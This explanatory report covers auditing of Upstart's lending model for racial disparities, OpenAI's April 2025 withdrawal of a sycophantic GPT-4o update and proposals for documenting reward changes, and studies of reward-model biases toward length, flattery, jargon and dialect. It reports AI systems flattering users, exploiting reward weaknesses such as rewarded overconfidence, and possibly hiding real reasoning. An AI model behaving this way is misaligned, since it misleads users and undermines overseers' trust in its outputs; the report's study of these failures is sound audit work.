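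Black applicants' ratio was below 0.90 in all three quarters the monitor reported on (the first and third of 2021 and the first of 2022). Women had a ratio below 1 but above 0.90, as did Hispanic applicants in 2022. The exact ratios are confidential. The monitor also found some gaps in interest rates, but none large enough to meet its threshold. *National Mortgage News*'s "Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities" quotes Upstart's reply that the approval gap was an "industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores.

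### Whether an input stands in for a protected trait

Relman Colfax tested separately for inputs that act as proxies for race, because an approval gap can arise without one. It defined a close proxy as an input, such as a small geographical area, that improves the model's predictions solely or largely because it correlates with a protected trait.

The team first tried to predict each borrower's race, sex or age group from Upstart's inputs. It scored these predictions by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of people flagged as members of a group who belong to it with the share of the group's members who are flagged. For comparison, it also scored random guesses based only on each group's share of borrowers.

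| Trait predicted | Random guessing | Logistic regression on all inputs | Random forest on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor judged the gains for race and sex too small to matter. Individual inputs also predicted both traits poorly. They predicted age well, which is unsurprising because many of them measure lengths of time.

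The team next tested whether the inputs that predicted age had any other use. It trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on those 62 and over, each time with and without those inputs. If an input helps only by telling the two groups apart, it should be useless within either one. Removing the inputs had a small but statistically significant effect on accuracy in at least one of the groups, so the monitor concluded that they were not acting solely as proxies for age.

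This reasoning is weaker for age than it would be for sex. Everyone in the younger group is under 62, but graduation year could still help the model by separating 25-year-old borrowers from 60-year-olds. Upstart already capped some inputs that measure time, much as a lender might treat all accounts older than 120 months alike. The monitor recommended a tighter cap on graduation year as a precaution, and Upstart agreed.

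Relman Colfax also warned that a machine-learning model can combine inputs internally, and that a combination might act as a proxy for race even if no single input does. The firm's method could not detect such proxies in Upstart's model, so it could not rule them out.

### The search for an alternative model

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that meets the same business need with smaller gaps between groups. To look for one, the team chose a subset of Upstart's inputs, adjusted the training settings, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy and the gaps between groups. An optimisation program guided the search through many subsets.

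Upstart measured accuracy with a confidential error score, where lower is better. The monitor focused on two alternative models, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Ability to identify defaulters (F1) | About the same | Lower, especially among riskier borrowers |

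Both would have raised the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 would have brought every group to at least 0.90, but the monitor considered its loss of accuracy too large and would probably have recommended Model 2.

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's predictions are exactly right, so any different prediction from an alternative model counts as a mistake. The estimates also cannot show how many refused applicants would have repaid. Still, a lender would have reason to worry about a 3.6% fall in expected profit, even though Upstart would have earned more in fees from the extra loans.

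Upstart updated its model before the team finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. The monitor also didn't check whether Model 2 predicted risk much less accurately for some groups, though this was one of its conditions for recommending a model. Instead, it recommended that Upstart run the same kind of search on later versions.

### How much accuracy to give up

The 2020 agreement called for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" but did not define the phrase. The monitor and Upstart never agreed on what it required.

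Their disagreement is easiest to see with invented error scores for two models on the same five batches of loans.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 70 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 130 | 100 |
| Alternative | 75 | 95 | 105 | 115 | 135 | 105 |

The current model's scores have a standard deviation of 22.4. Dividing this by √5 gives a standard error of 10 for the average, the same figure that the monitor calculated for Upstart's model. Relman Colfax would accept any alternative whose average was no more than one standard error worse, so here it would accept the alternative at 105. It reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it deployed its own model.

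Upstart compared the two models batch by batch. In this example, the alternative is 5 points worse on every batch, so Upstart would reject it. The current model's scores vary mainly because some batches are harder for both models to predict.

Upstart's comparison is the better test of which model is more accurate, but the monitor was asking whether the loss of accuracy was large enough to matter in practice. It had some evidence that small losses might not last. The team trained two models on loans made before December 2018, including an alternative with smaller gaps. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five batches of the newer loans. However, the team had used data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so the 2019 loans were not a fully independent test.

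The monitor's limit has its own weakness, because it depends on how much testing the company does. Relman Colfax calculated that with the 15 or more batches Upstart normally used, the permitted loss would shrink from 10 points to about 5, which Model 2 would only just meet. The amount of error a lender can tolerate does not change with the number of batches. A limit based on the lender's other decisions would be easier to defend. Some lenders keep using a model unless its accuracy on newer loans falls by more than 5%, and they could allow an alternative model the same loss. Under that approach, Upstart might have had a case for a strict limit, since it typically required an improvement of only one point before replacing a model.

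By March 2024 Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and testing before every update. In a joint announcement with the two groups, Upstart maintained that the monitor's approach to alternatives would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. It offered its own search method, which it claimed could substantially reduce the approval gap, but the monitor did not validate that claim. Upstart planned to use its newest search technique mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80, because of the cost.

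Relman Colfax warned that lenders will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model if they require it to be as accurate as their current one. Developers have already tuned the current model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse. The monitorship improved Upstart's testing, but the monitor published no figures showing that the approval gap had narrowed.

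### The law as of December 2026

The dispute mattered legally because of the effects test. Under Regulation B's official interpretation at the time, a lender could break the law if its business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a practice with a smaller disparate impact. No court had decided how close in accuracy two credit models had to be for this test to apply. Even so, in examinations published in January 2025, CFPB examiners directed some credit-card lenders to search for less discriminatory models, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog.

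The CFPB then significantly shifted its fair-lending work. The *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* attributes the shift to several executive orders. Since the CFPB's rule removing the effects test came into force on 21 July 2026, Regulation B has given lenders no reason to look for a model like Model 2. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, so tests for close proxies remain relevant.

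The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB over the rule on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, one of the parties to the Upstart agreement, represent them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, and the rule remains in force.

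Some states still apply their own effects test to lending. The Supreme Court also held in 2015 that discriminatory effects are covered by the federal Fair Housing Act, which applies to housing-related credit but not to an ordinary car loan.

### Removing features or comparing whole models

In the fairness part of their FinRegLab study, Blattner and Spiess tested whether a lender could reduce a gap by dropping the few features most responsible for it. Dropping them made the models less accurate and barely reduced the gaps. Automated tools that searched across whole models produced alternatives with smaller gaps for a given level of accuracy.

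The correlations in credit data help explain why. When one input is removed, the others can still provide much of the same information, so the model loses some detail but produces much the same gap. Relman Colfax also removed inputs in its search, but it judged each combination by the retrained model's accuracy and gaps, not by how much each input had been blamed beforehand.

The monitor's own results support the same conclusion. Its proxy tests did not identify any single input as a likely stand-in for race, and a list of suspicious features would have missed two things the monitor found. It found a gap for Black applicants by comparing outcomes, and a way to narrow that gap by comparing many models.

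A developer could run a similar search before reinforcement learning by training several reward models on different selections of preference data, then comparing their accuracy and their sensitivity to proxy features. Before seeing the candidate models, the developer should decide how much accuracy it is willing to lose and have someone outside the reward team enforce that limit.

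## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the documentation of reward changes

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. This is the best-known case of a reward change that went wrong in a chatbot. Upstart's monitor could retrain the model it was examining, but here the public has to rely mainly on two short accounts by OpenAI and on journalists' later interviews with its staff. According to the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

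### What OpenAI changed

In its first account, OpenAI wrote only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, gives the details. Staff test many small changes to training separately, combine the promising ones into one model, and evaluate that model for release. During reinforcement learning they use several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

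The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say whether it had trained a reward model on these ratings or used them some other way. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

Changes to a reward can pass separate tests and still fail together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the existing reward scores a candid answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one. A new signal from user ratings shifts the difference by 0.6 towards the flattering answer, and a second change to the reward does the same. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 with either change alone, but with both the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

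OpenAI suspected something like this but did not establish it.

| | What OpenAI stated as fact | What OpenAI suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | It had been holding sycophancy in check | The changes together weakened its influence |
| User ratings | They can favour agreeable answers | They probably amplified the shift |
| The combination | Each change had looked beneficial alone | Together they may have made the model sycophantic |
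| Memory | It made sycophancy worse in some cases | Nothing further; OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect |

Neither account reports the obvious experiment of retraining the model without the ratings signal and comparing the two versions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, states the cause more firmly, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That fits OpenAI's suspicion but doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

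### Why the update passed its checks

OpenAI tested the combined model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, with generally good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it.

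The A/B test was a particularly weak check on this change. One of its measures was the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal came from the same buttons. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better.

Expert testers chat with each new model before release. OpenAI reported that some of them thought this one felt slightly off and some were more concerned about tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

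Hill and Valentino-DeVries described a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told them that the team had found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if these discussions never became a formal test result. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

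OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back a model with good test results. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add a commercial reason to favour the test results. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to this version daily, and how often users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI.

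### How OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Saturday its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

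The late March version that OpenAI restored also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but these cannot be attributed to the April update, which was fully in use for only a few days.

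OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to expert testers. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before release. These changes mostly concern the finished language model. In its first account, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback so as to favour users' long-term satisfaction, but it gave no details of the new reward.

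### What users were told

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April 2025 mention better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a "more proactive" way of responding. They do not mention the new reward signal. OpenAI later conceded that its notes contained too little information, and promised to explain known limitations even when announcing small updates.

OpenAI has kept that promise unevenly. The notes for a voice update in June 2025 list known limitations, but the two entries for updates to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 do not. In one of them, OpenAI wrote that the model "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and relevance, but did not explain how the feedback entered training. Almost a year after the sycophancy incident, readers could not tell from such an entry whether OpenAI had changed a reward.

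Detailed entries are possible. In February 2026 OpenAI published a dated list of several changes to the thinking time of one of its models, including a change it had made by accident.

### Reward Reports and model cards

Three years earlier, researchers had proposed a document for recording reward changes. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) set out the idea for policymakers, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed it into a template. The template's six sections cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance.

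Several of the questions would have been relevant to the GPT-4o update. Developers have to explain how they scaled the different parts of a reward and what biases might enter the measurements. They also have to list "oversight metrics", which they monitor but leave out of the reward, and explain why they left them out. Sycophancy could have been one such metric. The maintenance section sets a schedule for revising the report and lists events that would require an earlier revision, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. It also contains a log of every change and the reason for it.

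Gilbert and colleagues consider this log the main difference from a model card, the usual short document about a trained model. A model card describes a model at one point in time, but the model may later change while the interface people use to reach it stays the same. Model cards also generally do not explain why the developers chose a learning method or what evidence would change their minds.

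The cards for openly published reward models usually list the underlying language model, the preference data and the scores on benchmarks such as RewardBench, all of which an auditor needs. But a card cannot show how much weight another developer will give the reward model's score alongside other signals, because that developer decides this later. Lambert and colleagues also asked whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values, whether developers treat disagreement between annotators as noise or information, and whether a preference about healthcare counts the same as one about food.

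The worked example of a Reward Report covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Meta also collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users for later training. When paid workers rated a sample of the same messages, about 70% of them agreed with users' likes and 79% with their dislikes. The report includes the question of how Meta would weight users' ratings against the paid labels from the original training, but no answer. The field about measurement and its possible biases is empty, although Gilbert and colleagues had help from Meta's designers.

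The example shows that a template can direct attention to the right question without producing an answer. Because a full Reward Report is long, developers might also be slow to fill one in for every update. A record of a single reward change could be much shorter.

### A record of one reward change

Such a record needs six fields. "Intended use" states what the signal should measure and on which prompts. "Data and raters" covers who gave the judgements, how many there were, what instructions the raters had and which judgements the developer discarded. "Known proxy features" lists properties that may raise the score without making an answer better, with a measured effect for each. The developer should mark untested features as untested, so that readers do not mistake an empty field for a good result.

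In the field for weights, the developer should record each weight together with the typical score difference it multiplies, before and after the change, because signals can have different scales. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings signal 0.2. If two answers typically differ by 1 point on the main signal and by 5 on the ratings signal, the typical contributions are 0.8 and 1.0, so the ratings signal has more influence despite its smaller weight.

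The last two fields are changes since the previous version and conditions for withdrawal. The conditions should name a measure, a limit, the person who acts when the model crosses the limit, and the version to restore. Someone unfamiliar with the system should be able to follow the record, as the 2011 bank guidance required of model documentation.

Here is the record for the GPT-4o update, as far as public sources allow.

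| Field | What is public | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | To make better use of user feedback; a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong | Which prompts the signal applied to |
| Data and raters | ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Number of ratings, period, choice of users, filtering, and whether OpenAI trained a reward model on them |
| Known proxy features | Agreeableness, which OpenAI named after the withdrawal | Size of the effect; any other features; any test of the signal before training |
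| Weights between signals | OpenAI believed the main signal had lost influence | All weights and scales, before and after |
| Changes since the last version | New ratings signal; changes to memory; fresher data | The rest of the list, which OpenAI ended with "among others" |
| Conditions for withdrawal | None | The whole field |

Every row is incomplete, and the fields for weights and withdrawal contain nothing usable. OpenAI may have had much of the missing information on file. A public record could leave out some details that an independent auditor could still see. A company may not want competitors to copy its methods, and publishing a weakness could help people exploit it.

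### What a 2026 system card discloses

A system card is the document a laboratory publishes about a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is far longer than the 2025 release notes, but its section on data and training names no reward signals, raters or weights. That section states that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason. Elsewhere the card says that OpenAI improved its "grading during reinforcement learning" and that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. An auditor would want to know how large those penalties are and who or what decides that a model has cheated.

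OpenAI does state in the card that it is fairly confident its grading put no significant direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks acceptable may learn to hide its real reasons.

OpenAI is much more precise about its tests. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 so that long answers don't gain an undeserved advantage. Since OpenAI can publish a length penalty for a test, it could also publish one for a reward. The card also has a dated change log, but this records corrections to test results and revisions to the text, not the reward changes that Gilbert and colleagues proposed logging. Other laboratories may disclose more or less.

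### Whether a record would have stopped the release

A sceptic could reply that poor documentation was not the problem in April 2025. OpenAI already had a written principle against sycophancy, and its testers had noticed something was wrong, but the people in charge released the model anyway. If they had been required to fill in a form, they might have recorded that some testers were uneasy and users were positive, and made the same decision. The JPMorgan case gives this objection some support, since the bank's reviewers noted the risk of the manual spreadsheets and still approved the model.

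But the objection assumes that the burden of proof would have stayed on the testers. They had only an impression to set against favourable numbers, so in practice they had to justify holding the model back. Suppose OpenAI had written beforehand that it would not release a model if several expert testers objected to its manner, unless a named executive explained in writing why they were wrong. Their unease would then have stopped the release by default.

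Keeping a record would also have led OpenAI to ask the question earlier. Before training began, a developer adding a signal from users' approval would have had to fill in the field for known proxy features, and flattery was an obvious candidate. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. If OpenAI had written "untested" in that field, it could have run such a test before the completed training and good A/B results made the update harder to abandon.

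There is a little evidence that measured limits make it easier to withdraw a model update. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more answers with flagged content. The company did not say whether it had set a limit in advance. By September 2026 it had also introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use of a model.

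A company can still overrule its own limit. The record only makes that harder to do without anyone noticing.

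## Testing reward models for sensitivity to length, flattery and other proxy features

A record of a reward change should list the known proxy features and a measured effect for each. To measure an effect, an auditor changes only that feature of an answer and records how much the score changes. If padding an answer to twice its length raises its score from 2.0 to 2.6, the effect on that answer is 0.6. The average effect over many answers is the reward model's sensitivity to padding.

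The 2011 bank guidance called for the same kind of sensitivity analysis, but the analysis is easier to do on a credit record than on text. A tester can change an applicant's number of credit inquiries from one to four without changing the other rows. It is much harder to make an answer longer without also changing its detail, tone or clarity.

### Why the auditor rewrites each answer twice

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in an existing collection is a misleading test of sensitivity to length, because long answers usually differ in other ways too, such as containing more detail. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of film reviews in which the negative ones also have more typing errors. Comparing average scores would then count points the model had deducted for typos as an effect of negativity. Collecting more reviews of the same kind would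 not help.

A better method is to ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only the chosen property, but the model makes other changes too. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), therefore rewrites each answer, rewrites the result to restore the original property, and compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the model, so its habitual corrections should cancel out.

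They tested this with a property that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. These are the scores that an open reward model gave two of the reviews:

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | vowel, with typos: −7.6 | consonant: −5.6 | vowel: −5.6 |
| Review 2 | consonant, no typos: −5.2 | vowel: −5.2 | consonant: −5.1 |

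The effect of the vowel is the score with it minus the score without it. Comparing the two originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. Comparing each review's two rewrites, as RATE does, gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, which is close to the true answer. Across the whole set, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two methods' errors grew.

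For several leading reward models, simply comparing existing long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than RATE did. One of these models was designed partly to correct another's length bias. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have begun to penalise complexity. RATE is also cheap to use, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

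RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the property under test without interacting with it. The first assumption may not hold for length, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one, and these changes do not cancel. The auditor can reduce the problem by testing "say the same in more words" separately from "add relevant detail". The auditor should also report the effects of adding and removing a property separately, because they can differ.

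### Five features and an attempted repair

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test five features common in machine-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they produced a pair of answers to each of 100 questions, with the feature exaggerated in one answer. Three people judged every pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference. The researchers ran the pairs through four open reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three commercial language models acting as judges.

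One study tested four reward models on pairs of answers in which one answer exaggerated a feature such as length or jargon. It measured how often the models chose the exaggerated answer and how often their choices differed from the human majority's. The models chose the list-formatted answer in 89.5% of the pairs that tested lists and the longer answer in 60.1% of those that tested length. Their choices differed from the majority's on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Lists produced the least disagreement because people chose them about as often as the models did, so a strong preference for a feature is not enough to show a fault.

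Reward models and people can also choose flattering answers at similar overall rates but disagree on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs because they favored flattery in different pairs. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

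Part of the cause was in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it just 54.4% of the time, so a slight preference in the data seems to have become much stronger in the models.

To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the altered version. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

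| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models had not favoured flattery or lists more than people did, and the repair made them favour these features less than people did. An auditor should therefore compare a model's choices with people's before correcting it.

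The gain on length may be small partly because length is hard to isolate. In the study's example, the longer answer about exercise also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it has more content and jargon as well as more words.

### Ten changes and 26 reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked whether a model favours a feature, while *Reward Auditor* tests whether a model can still tell a better answer from a worse one when the prompt, or the form of both answers, changes. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference between the two answers' scores into the probability that the model assigns to the better answer. The paper calls this probability confidence. If the better answer scores 2 points higher before the change and 1 point higher after it, confidence falls from 88% to 73%. An accuracy test would miss this fall because the better answer still scores higher.

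The paired test compares each case with its own altered version. If a change had no systematic effect, each rise or fall in confidence could equally well have gone the other way. The auditor therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If that happens in 4 of 999 random trials, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. A model fails only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a margin the auditor considers tolerable.

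Testing ten changes on each of 26 models makes 260 tests. At the usual 5% level, about 13 would look significant by chance even if every model were sound. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses it reports. With ten tests, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on up to 0.05. It finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that test and all those ranked before it. *Reward Auditor* sets looser limits for whichever group of changes, those to prompts or those to answers, seems to have the higher share of real weaknesses.

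These are the results on chat questions from RM-Bench, a public benchmark:

| What changed | Change | Models with a significant weakness, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Quotation marks or other emphasis | 2 |
| Prompt | Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt | Wrong or swapped characters | 11 |
| Prompt | Random username added | 12 |
| Prompt | Random web link added | 13 |
| Answers | Longer and more detailed | 4 |
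| Answers | Markdown headings and structure | 9 |
| Answers | Translated, longer and structured | 11 |
| Answers | Synonyms for key words | 20 |
| Answers | Translated | 22 |

According to the study's text, 21 models failed on both kinds of change, but its detailed results mark only 15. Another seven had weaknesses only when the answers changed, and four had none. The models held up much better on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

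Only four models became less confident when both answers grew longer, but the other 22 may still have a length bias. A model that added three points to every long answer would pass this test, because lengthening both answers would not change the gap between their scores. To detect that bias, the auditor has to lengthen only one answer, so an audit needs both kinds of test.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

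*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting one bias in a reward model can appear to work even though the model being trained learns to exploit another weakness instead.

They define a spurious feature relative to an audit distribution, which is the collection of prompts and answers the auditor examines. A feature is spurious if, once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed, it gives no further information about the answer's expected true quality. For length, this means that

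E[true quality | prompt, other listed features]

is the same for short and long answers. The label therefore depends on the audit. If the auditor lists "relevant detail" as a feature, length may add nothing and count as spurious. If detail is missing from the list, length will help predict quality because it stands in for detail, and it will count as relevant.

A repair can go wrong. Suppose a reward model overvalues both length and confidence, and the developer subtracts 2 points from long answers.

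| Answer | True quality | Original score | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Short and careful | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Short and overconfident | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The penalty removes the advantage of length, as the developer intended. But the overconfident answer now has the highest score, so training will favour it.

Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in real training runs. They trained a small Llama model against an open reward model, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated each run four times.

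| Measure after training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. A developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the repair a success. The experiment covers one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often it does.

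The researchers also prove that no score computed only on the audited answers can rule this out. They construct four cases that have identical audit data, including the true quality of every answer, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. The same repair succeeds in one case and succeeds with a side effect in another. In the other two, it replaces one bias with another or removes something useful.

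A second proof shows that it would be enough for the auditor to examine answers from policies optimised before and after the repair, and to measure true quality and the other spurious features in both. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with all of this reported. They recommend using at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. The auditor can use best-of-n sampling instead of a training run, so the check can be done before reinforcement learning begins.

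Lenders have a related problem. In the FinRegLab study, dropping the features most responsible for a gap between groups barely reduced the gap. But a lender can still measure that gap on the same applicants, whereas correcting a reward model may leave its developer with a different fault that nobody was measuring, in answers produced after the audit.

### Biases from the underlying language model

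Reward models inherit some biases from the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues, who found the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models, also tested whether more preference data would remove it. They trained pairs of reward models, one on each base, with identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences. The gap narrowed early in training, then settled about a third of the way through without closing. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and about 100,000 preferences were needed to largely overcome it.

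That figure is not a safe general rule. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 preferences. Another research group's models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, although its training method was designed to preserve more of the base model. An auditor could train a second reward model from a different base model on the same preferences. If the two reward models disagree, the annotators' choices alone cannot explain the difference.

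### Dialects and social groups

Proxy features in the credit sense, which stand in for group membership, need the same careful testing. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, by using rules to translate a benchmark's prompts and answers. All 17 models became worse at picking the better answer, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. One model preferred a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was in African American Language.

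The evidence that the models penalise the dialect itself is more mixed. On the translated benchmark, all 17 models scored the mainstream versions higher. On pairs written by people, six did so, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. Part of this discrepancy may come from which version was the rewrite. In the benchmark it was the dialect version, and reviewers had rated such translations only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. In the human-written pairs it was the mainstream version. Some models may therefore have penalised awkward rewriting, the kind of error RATE is meant to cancel.

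*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models by pairing the same correct answer with a question written in each of two dialects. Eight showed a significant gap between the two scores, but the gaps were small and their direction varied with the type of task. They are also hard to interpret, because the two versions of the question are different prompts and a reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts. To find out whether a dialect affects training, an auditor should compare answers to the same prompt.

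Averages can hide bias against groups. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models on pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one that contradicted it. One popular model, Skywork-8B, looked almost neutral overall. Converting its published scores into percentages gives a different picture for each type of stereotype:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Share in which Skywork-8B preferred the stereotype |
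|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Occupation | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| **All** | **2,123** | **51%** |

Two tests of gender bias also gave conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B was almost perfectly balanced when the researchers swapped only the pronouns in a sentence, yet it scored the stereotyped option higher in about two-thirds of pairs, more than any of the other four models they studied closely. Another model, InternLM2-7B, scored stereotypes so low that it ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of cases. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reversed that preference. An audit should therefore report results by group, use more than one test and vary the prompt.

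Group biases in a reward model can affect what the trained system produces. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that optimising against reward models for image generators disproportionately sexualised female subjects and reduced demographic diversity.

### Who decides which features are illegitimate

The US Congress has barred lenders from scoring applicants on race or sex. No comparable list exists for reward models, and most of the features in these tests sometimes make an answer better. A beginner's question about mortgages may need a long answer, and a doctor may want technical terms. A translated answer is useless to someone who cannot read the language, but a reward model should still recognise which of two translated answers is more accurate.

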